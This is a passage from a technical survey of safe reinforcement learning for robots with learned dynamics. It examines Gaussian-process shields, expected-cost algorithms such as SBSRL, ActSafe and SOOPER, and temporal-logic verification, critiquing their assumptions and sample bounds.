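where x₀ is a resting state and u₀ is the input that holds the system there. An existing toolbox computes a polytope around x₀ that the backup never leaves. The learned policy can be any neural network, because only the backup runs through the multi-step GP prediction, which uses moment matching.

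The shield places an ellipsoid of z standard deviations around the predicted state at every step. All ellipsoids must lie in the safe region, and the last one must lie in the invariant set. If the last predicted state in the running example is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then z = 3.82 gives the interval 0.8 ± 0.19, which fits into |x| ≤ 1. The safe region can have flat outer faces and can exclude obstacles that are boxes or other convex polytopes. Combining these faces and obstacles can describe quite irregular regions.

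For the guarantee over a whole run, the theorem adds up the risks of the individual steps:

Pr(any violation in T steps) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

This is a union bound and holds even if the risks depend on each other. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 0.98, and one of 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.90. (Their results table gives the risk per step as 10⁻⁵, but most of its bounds match 10⁻⁴.)

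For an unlimited run, the risk permitted at each step has to shrink over time so that the total stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε/((t + 1)²π²) at step t. With ε = 0.02, the ellipsoids have to widen from about 2.9 standard deviations at the start to 5.9 after a thousand steps, so the shield becomes stricter.

The check doesn't quite guarantee the risk per step that this sum requires, because it chooses z from the normal distribution of a single variable. For a Gaussian with four coordinates, an ellipsoid of 3.82 standard deviations contains 99.4% of the probability, not 99.99%. The chance of crossing any one flat face is still below 0.01%, but these risks add up over the steps of a recovery and the faces of the safe region. With four faces and 20 steps, the total could reach 0.5% for a single recovery. The actual risk is probably much lower, because most predicted states are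 far from most faces, but guaranteeing the stated bound requires a larger z.

The theorem also assumes that the predicted states are close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 sampled trajectories per task. The predictions for the cart and pole mostly passed, but those for the obstacle tasks failed at more than half of the steps. The deviations were small, but 5,000 samples are enough to detect them. However, an average of only 0.5 of those samples would fall beyond the 99.99% level, so the test provides little evidence about the rare events that matter most.

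Sampling the recovery directly would avoid the Gaussian assumption, but the shield would need about 46,000 trajectories without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁴. For a 20-step recovery of the cart and pole, the Gaussian check took 1.65 seconds, and a check with 5,000 samples took 35.6 seconds. Even the Gaussian check is too slow for a real cart and pole, which needs several decisions per second.

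### Returns and violations

Goodall and Belardinelli trained policies on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. They compared their shield with Bastani's original shield and a later extension, dynamic model predictive shielding. Both of these baselines were given the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances or sensor noise. The other two baselines, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, are reinforcement learning algorithms that are given no information about the dynamics and limit only the expected cost. Each table entry gives the average return, followed by the share of safe runs at the end of training.

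| Task | GP shield | Original shield | Dynamic shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, second reward | 30.7; 100% | 43.2; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98% | 171.0; 81% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3; 100% | 85.1; 100% | 81.2; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 73.2; 88% |
| Obstacle in the way | 22.9; 100% | −1.8; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 94% | 34.2; 0% |
| Two obstacles | 15.5; 100% | −1.1; 100% | 11.3; 100% | 8.6; 92% | 33.4; 0% |
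| Straight road with a speed limit | 23.0; 100% | 22.7; 100% | 22.8; 100% | 22.9; 97% | 22.9; 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 98% | 624; 0% |

The GP shield had the highest return among the fully safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. Some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. With two obstacles, for example, the standard error was 6 for the GP shield and 8 for the dynamic shield. Even so, the GP shield, which uses learned dynamics, kept up with shields that had the true dynamics.

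The table shows safety only at the end of training. The GP started from random experience, and the shield let some violations through until the GP was accurate enough. The theorem doesn't cover this phase because it assumes the GP's error bound already holds. SafeMPC avoids the problem by collecting its first data under the backup controller.

On the cart and pole with the second reward, CPO got about five times as much reward as the GP shield, but it violated constraints in 2% of runs. In some tasks, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield after training, so the engineer can't remove the shield later.

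The shield kept the hopping robot, which has eleven state coordinates, safe, but the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The robot's return of 1,000 is just the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that such systems need better backup controllers with larger invariant sets. They also expect GP computations to become a problem beyond about 20 coordinates.

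### Where the backup policy comes from

A backup policy and its invariant set are a safety proof for part of the state space, and it isn't obvious how an engineer could obtain them when the dynamics are unknown. Goodall and Belardinelli explicitly assume privileged access to them. In their experiments, they computed the backup's gains by linearising the simulator's equations, and for the cart and pole and the car in the valley they also used those equations to compute the invariant set. The backup's designer therefore already knew the dynamics that the GP had to learn.

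For the hopping robot, an ellipsoid was enlarged step by step, and 256 trajectories were simulated at each size. If none of 256 independent trajectories leaves the set, the chance of a trajectory leaving could still be about 1%, a hundred times the permitted risk per step. The test can suggest a useful set but can't prove that it is invariant.

Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller for their pendulum from an inaccurate model, with too small a mass and no friction, which is closer to what an engineer faces in practice. However, they took the terminal set from the true region of attraction. They acknowledge that suitable sets are hard to find for general systems and suggest using methods that certify a region of attraction from data. The Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues could do this, but it needs its own stabilising policy and a grid over the states.

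The assumption is much easier to defend when the system has a natural resting state. A hanging pendulum with friction comes to rest with its motor off, whatever its exact mass. In the speed-limit tasks, the invariant set was the set of permitted speeds, because the vehicle could always slow down. In the obstacle tasks, the robot only had to stop before hitting anything. A drone, a walking robot or a chemical reactor may have no such state, and stopping a car on a motorway is unsafe.

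For these systems, an engineer can fall back on a cautious error bound. In the running example, e = 0.3 was enough to certify the set |x| ≤ 1 before any learning. A shield could then use data to move beyond this set without recomputing it. But if the bound has to be too large, there is no invariant set to start from.

### Planning for many possible dynamics

SafeMPC's ellipsoids allow for the worst error at every step and add a margin for each approximation. Manish Prajapat and colleagues instead plan with complete functions sampled from the GP, so each sample has one consistent error throughout the plan. According to Vignola and colleagues, the predictive controller in this 2026 work enforces the constraints on all the sampled dynamics together.

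The proof needs at least one sample that lies close to the true dynamics everywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of M samples is within ζ of the truth if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where d is the number of state coordinates and B is the known limit on the RKHS norm. The term φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the GP stays within ζ of its mean. A small additional margin on the constraints then covers the remaining difference of ζ.

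For δ = 0.01, φ(ζ) = 2 and one coordinate, the bound requires 54 samples when B = 1 and about 3,100 when B = 3. With two coordinates and B = 3, it requires about two million. Vignola and colleagues, who use the same bound to train policies, call it a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. As with β = 2, the theorem doesn't cover experiments that use fewer samples than the bound requires.

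In a second 2026 paper, Prajapat and colleagues make exploration a constraint on a predictive controller's plan. Many algorithms instead add a bonus for uncertain states to the objective, and the engineer has to tune its size. When the plan already satisfies the constraint, the controller can pursue its task without a bonus.

All of these controllers must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which Vignola and colleagues cite as the main drawback of predictive control for safe exploration. When a controller uses sampled dynamics, the problem also contains a separate trajectory for each sample.

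### Neural networks and diffusion models that imitate a planner

An engineer can do most of this computation in advance by training a neural network to imitate the predictive controller. The controller solves its planning problem for many states, and the network learns to reproduce the resulting inputs. Evaluating the network on the machine takes little time, but its outputs differ slightly from the controller's, so the controller's safety proof no longer applies directly. Schoellig and colleagues list robustness margins and projection as two ways to satisfy the constraints despite this error.

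A robustness margin treats the network's error as an additional disturbance. In the running example, suppose the network's control input is always within 0.05 of the planner's. The combined error bound then rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the largest safe set shrinks from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 1.75. The margin requires a reliable bound on the network's error at every relevant state, but tests at sampled states can only estimate that bound.

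Projection replaces an unsafe output with the closest safe one, as a predictive safety filter does. If the network imitates a planner with the same model, constraints and terminal set as the filter, the planner's inputs would always pass, because each comes with a valid recovery plan. The filter then has to correct only the network's mistakes, so it should reduce performance only slightly. But projection requires the online optimisation that the network was meant to avoid. A shield with a fixed backup needs less computation but may reject some of the planner's inputs, since the planner can use recovery manoeuvres that the backup can't.

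Ordinary imitation has trouble when a state has several good actions. If a planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that minimises the average squared error may steer straight at the obstacle. A diffusion model can generate either action rather than their average. Its outputs are random, but the filter's proof still holds because the filter checks the input that the model generated.

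The filter can still spoil such a policy's performance. Suppose the diffusion model steers left around an obstacle at one step and right at the next. The filter prevents a collision, but the robot may keep switching direction in front of the obstacle until it has to stop. Generating a sequence of inputs and following it for several steps would make the choice more consistent. Schoellig and colleagues also mention generative policies with built-in constraints, which could avoid some corrections by proposing suitable inputs.

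Corrections can also lead the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered, where the network's next proposal may be worse. Including the filter during training can reduce this problem. Goodall and Belardinelli start their simulated training runs from states that the shielded system has visited, and end each run at the first unsafe state, with no further reward. This teaches the policy to avoid situations where the shield would have to intervene.

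## General policies with a limit on expected cost

Every filter in the last three sections needs a set of states that some controller can keep the system in. If Gaussian noise disturbs the state at every step, no bounded set has this property. A limit on expected cost still makes sense for such a system because it permits some unsafe behaviour and limits only the average amount.

### Judging a policy by its average cost

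A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a control task with random noise in which every step earns a reward r and incurs a separate cost c. For a run of T steps, the problem is to

maximise E[Σ r(x(t), u(t))] subject to E[Σ c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ D

where both averages are over the starting state and the noise. The engineer chooses c and the limit D. The cost could be 1 for every step inside a forbidden region, or the energy of each impact. If the engineer simply subtracted the cost from the reward, a policy could make up for a crash by earning more elsewhere. A separate limit rules this out.

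A computer can check whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost by simulating the policy many times with a model and averaging the costs. This works for any policy the computer can run, including a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, and it needs no Lyapunov or barrier function. Standard algorithms for CMDPs, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian from the previous section, aim to meet the limit by the end of training and may exceed it before then. The methods in this section try to meet it in every training run, even though the dynamics are unknown.

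They therefore need to know how much a model error can change the average cost. Let J(π, f) be the average total cost of policy π under the dynamics f. Vignola and colleagues bound the difference between two models f and f′ by

|J(π, f) − J(π, f′)| ≤ (T c_max/σ_w) E[Σ ‖f(x(t), u(t)) − f′(x(t), u(t))‖]

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. From the same state and input, both models predict a Gaussian distribution of the next state with the same width. If the centres are 0.01 apart and σ_w is 0.1, the two distributions overlap almost completely. Whatever the policy does next, it starts from nearly the same mix of states under both models.

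This is why the bound contains no Lipschitz constant for the policy. The Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues had to exclude steep policies because its dynamics had no noise to smooth out their jumps. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues could also allow other kinds of noise, but it would then require Lipschitz policies and a number of training runs that grows exponentially with T. The Gaussian noise also has to be large enough to help, since halving σ_w doubles the bound.

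### What an average can hide

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost, D, is also 1, a policy can be unsafe at every step of one 100-step run in every hundred, and safe in the rest, and still comply. Schoellig and colleagues therefore class CMDP constraints as soft.

A few test runs are unlikely to expose such a policy. Five runs miss the bad case 95% of the time, and even 128 runs miss it 28% of the time. Some of the experiments below used these numbers of runs to estimate costs.

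Some CMDPs have no fixed end and discount later costs, so a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. This gives late violations less weight, as does the discounted recursion for reachability filters. If early and late violations matter equally, a fixed run length or a γ very close to 1 is a better choice.

### Enforcing the limit on every sampled model

A cautious engineer would require the average cost to stay below D for every model inside the GP's confidence band. There are infinitely many such models, and nobody knows how to find the worst one in general. Vignola and colleagues replace them with M functions drawn at random from the GP, as the predictive controllers of Prajapat and colleagues do. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws these functions before learning and then repeats three steps:

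1. Clip every sampled function to the current confidence band.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose average cost is at most D minus a small margin under every sampled function, and which visits enough uncertain states.
3. Run this policy on the system and add the data to the GP.

For example, let D = 1 and the margin be 0.1, and suppose a policy's average costs under three sampled functions are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. SBSRL rejects the policy because the third cost exceeds 0.9, even though the mean is only 0.7. It may accept the policy later, when more data have narrowed the band and clipping has brought the third function closer to the truth. Suppose a function predicts a model error of 0.25 where the true error is 0.10. If the band now runs from 0.05 to 0.15, clipping changes the prediction to 0.15. Clipping never moves a function away from the truth as long as the truth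 lies inside the band.

SBSRL measures how many uncertain states a policy visits by adding up the GP's σ along the predicted run, and it requires the total to reach a threshold. This exploration constraint changes nothing if the safe policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. If only other safe policies meet it, SBSRL accepts a lower predicted reward to learn more. If no safe policy meets it, the GP is already accurate wherever a safe policy would go, so SBSRL drops the constraint and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

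### What the theorems assume and promise

The safety theorem needs three assumptions. The engineer must know a bound B on the RKHS norm of the model error, which is rarely available in practice. The noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step. At least one policy must stay below the cost limit by a margin Δ for every model within B√k(z, z) of the prior model.

If one of the sampled functions lies within ζ of the true dynamics in each of the d state coordinates, the bound on the difference in costs gives the margin that SBSRL subtracts from D:

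margin = ζ√d T²c_max/σ_w

This must be smaller than Δ, so that the initial safe policy always passes. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs and the one it finally returns meet the limit. The 2δ is the sum of one δ for the confidence band and one for the samples. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 90% chance that all the policies keep their average cost below D, though individual runs can still cost more than D.

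A second theorem also assumes that the kernel and prior model are Lipschitz and that the information gain grows slowly. It shows that SBSRL stops after finitely many runs, with a final policy whose reward is within ε of the best in a restricted set. Policies in this set stay slightly further below the cost limit, and a continuous path of such policies links each of them to an initial safe policy. Like SafeOpt, SBSRL can therefore miss a better policy that no such path reaches. The required number of runs grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so reducing ε to a tenth of its value takes at least a hundred times as many runs.

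### How many samples the proof needs

A random function from the GP stays within ζ of the prior model with probability exp(−φ(ζ)). The true dynamics differ from the prior model, and the chance of staying equally close to them is smaller, by a factor of exp(−B²/2) at worst. This has to happen in all d coordinates at once, so each sample succeeds with probability at least

p = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

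The chance that all M samples fail is at most (1 − p)^M. This is below δ if M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), the formula from the previous section.

For d = 4, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, p is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the formula requires about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their GP experiments, for which the formula guarantees only a 6 × 10⁻⁸ probability that at least one is close.

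Even φ = 3 is an optimistic assumption. Suppose a run has 100 steps, c_max = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and the GP's prior standard deviation is 1. To keep the margin below 0.5, ζ must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The probability that a random function is that close to the prior model at any given point is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, so φ is at least 13 and M must exceed 10²⁶. For φ to be 3, ζ must be at least 0.06, which makes the margin more than 12,000, although no run can cost more than 100. Shorter runs and a more accurate prior model would help, but nobody could satisfy the theorem's conditions for a task of this size.

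Far fewer samples work in practice, plausibly because the proof requires a stronger condition than safety does. The proof requires one sample to be close to the true function everywhere, but a policy is already safe if its expected cost under one sampled function is at least as high as its true expected cost. No theorem yet shows how many samples are needed to meet this weaker condition.

### The GP experiments

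Vignola and colleagues simulated two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The cart task started with some recorded data and the pendulum task with none. They repeated each experiment five times and compared three ways of sampling, each with M = 30. A return closer to zero is better.

| How the samples arise | Pendulum return | Cart and pole return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
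| Functions drawn once, then clipped | −190.3 | −274.8 | none |
| New functions from the updated GP for every run, then clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | small, cart and pole only |
| A new error drawn at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | none |

The mean and spread of the violations in the second row fit a single failure among the five repetitions.

The main experiments drew a new error at every step, because this is fast and matches an earlier method, ActSafe. Redrawing the error treats model uncertainty as noise, as PILCO does, and Vignola and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover it. The runs that drew the functions once followed the construction in the proof, but used far too few samples. The optimiser in all three versions also only penalised violations of the limit instead of ruling them out, so the safety theorem covers none of these runs.

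SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training and ended with near-optimal returns. A version that ignored the GP's uncertainty and checked only its mean prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks, which shows that the uncertainty matters. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five runs only exploring.

### From Gaussian processes to neural ensembles

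The computing time of an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which rules out long training on complex robots. For such systems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same data. Another network predicts a policy's cost separately for each member of the ensemble, and the policy must meet the limit for all five. Disagreement between the members replaces σ.

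This version was tested on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. Each test began with offline training on recorded data, which could come from an unsafe policy. Each task had 25 training runs, five from each of five such starting points. SBSRL met the cost limit throughout, while MBPO, a similar algorithm without a safety margin, exceeded it in some tasks. SBSRL also earned more reward than the baselines that stayed safe. On the cart and pole, ensembles with more than five members stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward.

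The ensemble version does not have the GP's guarantee, and Vignola and colleagues describe it as an empirical heuristic. The theorem needs at least one sample close to the true dynamics. The kernel and B determine how likely that is with a GP, but there is no such calculation for an ensemble. All five networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way into a region without data, and their disagreement would then be small where the error is large. Engineers can recalibrate the uncertainty by comparing predictions with new measurements, but these come from states the system has already visited, so the recalibration may not hold in the new states that exploration reaches.

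### The race car

The ensemble version also drove a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller sent 60 commands per second, and both the motors and the motion-capture cameras had delays. Adding recent measurements and commands to the state compensated for some of the delay but gave the networks 45 inputs, too many for a GP to handle easily.

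The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, which Vignola and colleagues limited to an average of 15 per run to allow light contact with the tyres. Such a limit suits minor damage that adds up, but it would also allow a collision that lost 150 in one of every ten runs if the other nine had no collisions.

A safe but slow policy first drove the car for 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, to collect data. SBSRL then trained on the car for 75 runs. Across three repetitions of this experiment, SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and met the cost limit throughout, while a version that used only the ensemble's mean cost prediction incurred higher costs. These results are encouraging but come without a guarantee. Like all methods in this section, SBSRL requires someone to return the system to its starting position after every run.

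### ActSafe: explore first, then earn reward

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proved that a learning algorithm can meet an expected-cost limit in every run while choosing among continuous policies of any form. The algorithm starts from a set of safe policies. It adds a new policy if the worst-case cost of a policy already in the set, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, is at most the limit D. For a number of runs it ignores the reward and chooses the safe policy that visits the most uncertain states, and then it optimises the reward.

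The allowance is very large. With T = 100, c_max = 1, σ_w = 0.1 and dynamics with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the allowance for two policies whose inputs differ by 0.001 at every step is more than 120, which again exceeds the highest possible cost of a run. The practical version therefore checks each policy's worst-case cost directly. Nobody can compute this exactly, so in the GP experiments As and colleagues estimate it as the highest cost among a set of simulated runs, with a new error drawn at every step.

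In those experiments, ActSafe incurred no cost during learning, while a version that used only the GP's mean incurred some. ActSafe's final policy earned less reward than the unsafe alternatives.

ActSafe also trained policies with 750,000 parameters to steer simulated robots from camera images, using an ensemble of neural networks. Instead of taking the worst case, it added the ensemble's disagreement to the cost, with a hand-tuned weight. The robots first collected 200,000 steps of data, during which violations didn't count. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the limit much less than its competitors, but it did so at least once in a further set of tasks with rare rewards. The theorem guarantees safety in all runs, so this result shows the difference between the GP and the ensemble.

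### Handing over to a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) protects each run with a backup policy, much as the shields in the previous section do. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that an engineer has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At every step, SOOPER makes a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the system takes the learned policy's proposed input and then follows the cautious policy. It adds this prediction to the cost so far. If the sum is below D, the learned policy keeps control. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

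For example, suppose D = 1, there is no discounting, and the run has accumulated a cost of 0.4. If the predicted remaining cost is at most 0.5, the total is at most 0.9 and the learned policy may continue. If the robot then bumps into something at a cost of 0.3, the same prediction gives a total of as much as 1.2, which exceeds D, so the cautious policy takes over. This rule needs no invariant set, but the cautious policy must itself meet the cost limit for every model that the prior knowledge allows.

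SOOPER trains the learned policy in a model where a run ends when the cautious policy takes over. The learned policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still have earned, so it learns to avoid the handover wherever it can do better by itself. The training problem no longer has a constraint, and ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore solve it.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the limit in every training run. They also show that the average shortfall in reward relative to the best safe policy tends to zero as the number of runs grows. The theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL guarantee good rewards only for the final policy.

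The proof adds a multiple of σ to the cost of each step, which makes the cost prediction pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, four state coordinates, σ_w = 0.1, a largest cost and kernel value of 1, and the β of 6.6 from the first section, that multiple is almost 20,000, so a σ of 0.001 would add about 20 to the cost of every step. A cautious policy with D = 1 would pass this test only where the model is already almost perfect.

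SOOPER's implementation again uses a neural ensemble. SOOPER was the only one of four algorithms to meet the cost limit in all five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those in the simulator where the cautious policy had trained. In five repetitions on the same kind of race car, it kept to the limit and roughly doubled the reward of a cautious policy from a simulator. SBSRL did better than SOOPER in the simulated comparison by Vignola and colleagues, but the hardware results can't be used to rank them because the two started from different policies and data.

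### Writing stricter requirements as costs

The most direct way to make an expected-cost limit strict is to set it to zero. For the pendulum, whose angular speed |ω| had to stay below 6, As and colleagues used the cost max(|ω| − 6, 0) with a limit of D = 0. Because this cost is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run, so the limit forbids any excess speed.

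The theorems can't cover a limit of zero, however. They assume Gaussian noise, which has a tiny but positive chance of pushing the speed above 6 at any step, so every policy has a positive average cost and the set of initial safe policies is empty. SBSRL also requires a policy whose cost is below the limit by a margin, which is impossible here because no policy can have a negative cost. If a simulated pendulum has no noise, a policy can meet the zero limit, but then the assumption of Gaussian noise fails.

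Vignola and colleagues say their definitions are consistent with ActSafe's, but for the same pendulum they give the cost as |ω| and the limit as 6. Taken literally, these definitions would limit the sum of the speeds over a whole run to 6 on average. In runs of 100 steps, the pendulum's average speed could then be at most 0.06, which is far stricter than a speed limit of 6. The choice of cost can therefore greatly change the requirement even when the algorithm stays the same.

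A small positive limit can be met even when the system is noisy. If each unsafe step costs 1, the average cost is at least the probability that a run contains any unsafe step, so setting the limit D to 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of runs are entirely safe. The limit can be much stricter than intended, however. If the system usually stays unsafe for 50 steps after leaving the safe region, D = 0.01 allows this in only one run in 5,000. Ending each run at its first unsafe step avoids this problem, because the average cost then equals the probability of a violation.

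The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER require a Lipschitz cost, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 isn't Lipschitz. The engineer can replace the jump with a ramp that starts shortly before the boundary and reaches 1 at the boundary, which makes the requirement slightly stricter. The safety theorem for SBSRL holds even with the jump, but its margin must now be smaller than 0.01, which requires an even smaller ζ and even more samples.

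MASE, a 2023 algorithm by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, changes the problem instead of the cost by requiring states to be safe with high probability. Wendl and colleagues object that it relies on an emergency stop that can freeze the system in any state, and that a car on a bend or a drone in flight has no such stop. Like Vignola and colleagues, they leave it to future work to guarantee with high probability that individual states are safe under policies as general as theirs.

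## Requirements about order and time: temporal logic with learned dynamics

An expected-cost limit adds up the costs incurred during a run and ignores their order. Suppose a robot must visit A, then B, and never enter C. It is in a corridor between A and B. Its position, heading and speed don't determine which way it should turn, because that depends on whether it has already been to A. A policy of the form u = π(x) always chooses the same action in the same state, so it can't be right in both cases.

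The robot needs a small memory of its progress. An automaton provides this with a finite list of modes and rules for switching between them:

- mode 0: the robot has not yet visited A;
- mode 1: it has visited A but not B since then;
- mode 2: it has visited both in the right order;
- mode 3: it has entered C.

Reaching A switches mode 0 to mode 1, and reaching B switches mode 1 to mode 2. Reaching B in mode 0 changes nothing. Entering C switches any mode to mode 3, which is permanent.

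The policy can now depend on the pair (x, q), where q is the mode. In this enlarged state space, the requirement is to reach mode 2 without entering mode 3, which is a reach-avoid task. If the robot keeps running after it reaches B, it must also be able to stay out of C from then on, so it still needs an invariant set.

### Two formal languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the robot's task as

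◇(A ∧ ◇B) ∧ □¬C

where ◇ means "eventually", □ "always", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not". Standard software translates such formulas into automata. Small slips can change the meaning completely. For example, ¬□C only says that the robot doesn't stay in C forever. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, print this form in an example that they describe in words as always avoiding the unsafe regions.

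LTL can also require repetition. The formula □◇A ∧ □◇B requires the robot to keep returning to both A and B forever. No run ever completes this task, so the automaton instead checks that certain modes keep recurring. If each lap carries even a small constant risk of failure, the robot will almost certainly fail eventually.

LTL describes order but has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals and works directly with measured quantities. If d is the distance to a charger in metres, the formula

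F[0,60] (0.5 − d ≥ 0)

says that the robot comes within half a metre of the charger in the next 60 seconds. F means "eventually", and G means "always". STL also measures how well a run satisfies a formula. This number, called robustness, is the largest margin in the interval for F and the smallest for G. If the robot gets as close as 0.3 metres, the robustness is 0.2. If it never gets closer than 0.8 metres, it is −0.3.

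### From a Gaussian process to a table of cells

An automaton has finitely many modes, but the robot's state is continuous. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, make the state finite too, by extending their earlier safety check to temporal logic. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate GP to each state coordinate under each available action.
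2. Divide the region of interest into cells, so that each cell lies entirely inside or outside every labelled area. One extra cell stands for everything beyond the region.
3. For each cell and action, compute where the GP's prediction sends the cell, and the largest σ in it.
4. Use the GP's confidence bound to find lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from each cell to every other.
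5. Compute lower and upper limits on the probability of satisfying the formula from each cell.

The table from step 4 is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are known only to within intervals.

The limits on the probability of a move depend on where the predicted image of a cell lies relative to the next cell. If the image lies entirely inside, only a model error larger than the gap to the border can prevent the move, which gives a useful lower limit. If the image lies entirely outside, only an error at least as large as the gap can cause the move, which gives a useful upper limit. If the image straddles the border, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't constrain the probability.

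For example, suppose a line is divided into three cells: the start S from 0 to 1, the target D from 1 to 2, and the forbidden cell O from 2 to 3. The GP predicts that every state in S moves to a point between 1.2 and 1.7. The state could land back in S only if the error exceeded 0.2, and in O only if it exceeded 0.3. Suppose the error stays below 0.2 with probability 0.95 and below 0.3 with probability 0.99.

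| Next cell | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.95 | 1 |
| O | 0 | 0.01 |

The worst distribution within these limits puts 0.95 on D, 0.01 on O and the remaining 0.04 on S, where the system starts again. The lower limit p on the probability of reaching D without entering O therefore satisfies p = 0.95 + 0.04p, so p ≈ 0.99. The upper limit is 1. S therefore satisfies a requirement that the probability be at least 0.95, but the result is undecided if the required probability is 0.995.

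Counting the second attempt in this calculation is questionable. In Jackson and colleagues' model, noise affects the measurements but not the motion, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The probabilities describe uncertainty about a fixed function, but the calculation draws a new error at every step, as PILCO does. An error that keeps the system in S once might keep it there forever. In the example, the confidence bound supports only 0.95, the probability that the first attempt succeeds.

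### A norm bound that doesn't hold

The confidence bound requires a limit B on the RKHS norm, and Jackson and colleagues claim to derive one:

B = sup|f| / √(inf k(x, x′))

This formula is wrong. If it were right, it would solve the problem that Fiedler and colleagues considered open, because engineers often know how large a function can get. But a limit on a function's size doesn't limit its norm, because a function within that limit can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and states between 0 and 1, the formula gives B = 1.65 for any function that stays between −1 and 1. If such a function falls from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.1, its norm is at least 14.

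The proof is wrong because it compares kernel values one pair at a time, whereas the norm depends on the whole matrix of values. The rest of the method still works if the engineer has a valid B from another source, but the guarantee is then no easier to obtain than those in earlier sections.

### Two dimensions and 91 hours

All the case studies are simulations with two state coordinates, each between −2 and 2. In the first, a linear system had to reach a target without first entering a forbidden area, with a probability of at least 95%. With 100 data points, the method classified some cells as definitely passing or failing. With 500 and 2,000 points, the undecided region shrank towards the one obtained with known dynamics. Some cells remain undecided even with known dynamics, because they contain both starting states that meet the requirement and starting states that don't.

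For a second linear system, the whole computation took 16 seconds with 65 cells and more than eight minutes with 1,601. In the longer run, the final check of the formula took only 0.2 seconds, and nearly all the time went into bounding the GP's predictions over each cell. More data can loosen these bounds unless the search for them also becomes finer.

The hardest case, a nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, took 91.2 hours, or about 20 seconds per cell. The same resolution in four dimensions would require 268 million cells, which would take about 170 years at 20 seconds each.

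These studies test only requirements of the form "reach D without entering O" or "stay inside the region". Jackson and colleagues write these requirements in a logic called PCTL, which attaches a required probability to each formula, and they mention LTL only as a possible extension. For the robot's task, one would combine each cell with each of the four modes. This adds little work, because the mode doesn't affect the physics and the transition limits can be reused.

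### Checking a controller and finding one

Jackson and colleagues take the worst case over the actions as well as over the probabilities. In one study, a system could switch between two linear laws of motion, and the method found the starting states from which the system stayed in the region however it switched. To check a specific controller, the engineer can record data with that controller running and learn the system and controller together. The controller may be a black box such as a neural network, as long as the combined system meets the norm assumption. If the controller changes, the engineer has to record new data.

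Finding a controller requires a small change to the calculation. In each cell and mode, the computer chooses the action with the highest worst-case probability of success:

p(cell) = max over actions, min over permitted probabilities, of Σ (probability of next cell) × p(next cell)

The resulting controller is a lookup table from cells and modes to actions. Jackson and colleagues rule out such a table for their own model because the controller receives only noisy measurements, which are not enough to determine which cell the system is in when it is near a border.

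A finite table can also provide a filter for safety rules that involve memory. Under the rule "never enter the workshop before the door is shut", the workshop is forbidden in one mode and allowed in the next, so no single set of safe positions describes the rule. A computer can instead find all pairs of cell and mode from which some choice of actions avoids a violation forever. A filter then blocks any action that might lead out of these pairs. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced such filters, which they call shields, to reinforcement learning in 2017. A shield can only enforce rules that a run breaks at a definite moment. It can't enforce "eventually visit A", because a robot that hasn't visited A yet might still do so.

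### A neural policy for a temporal-logic task

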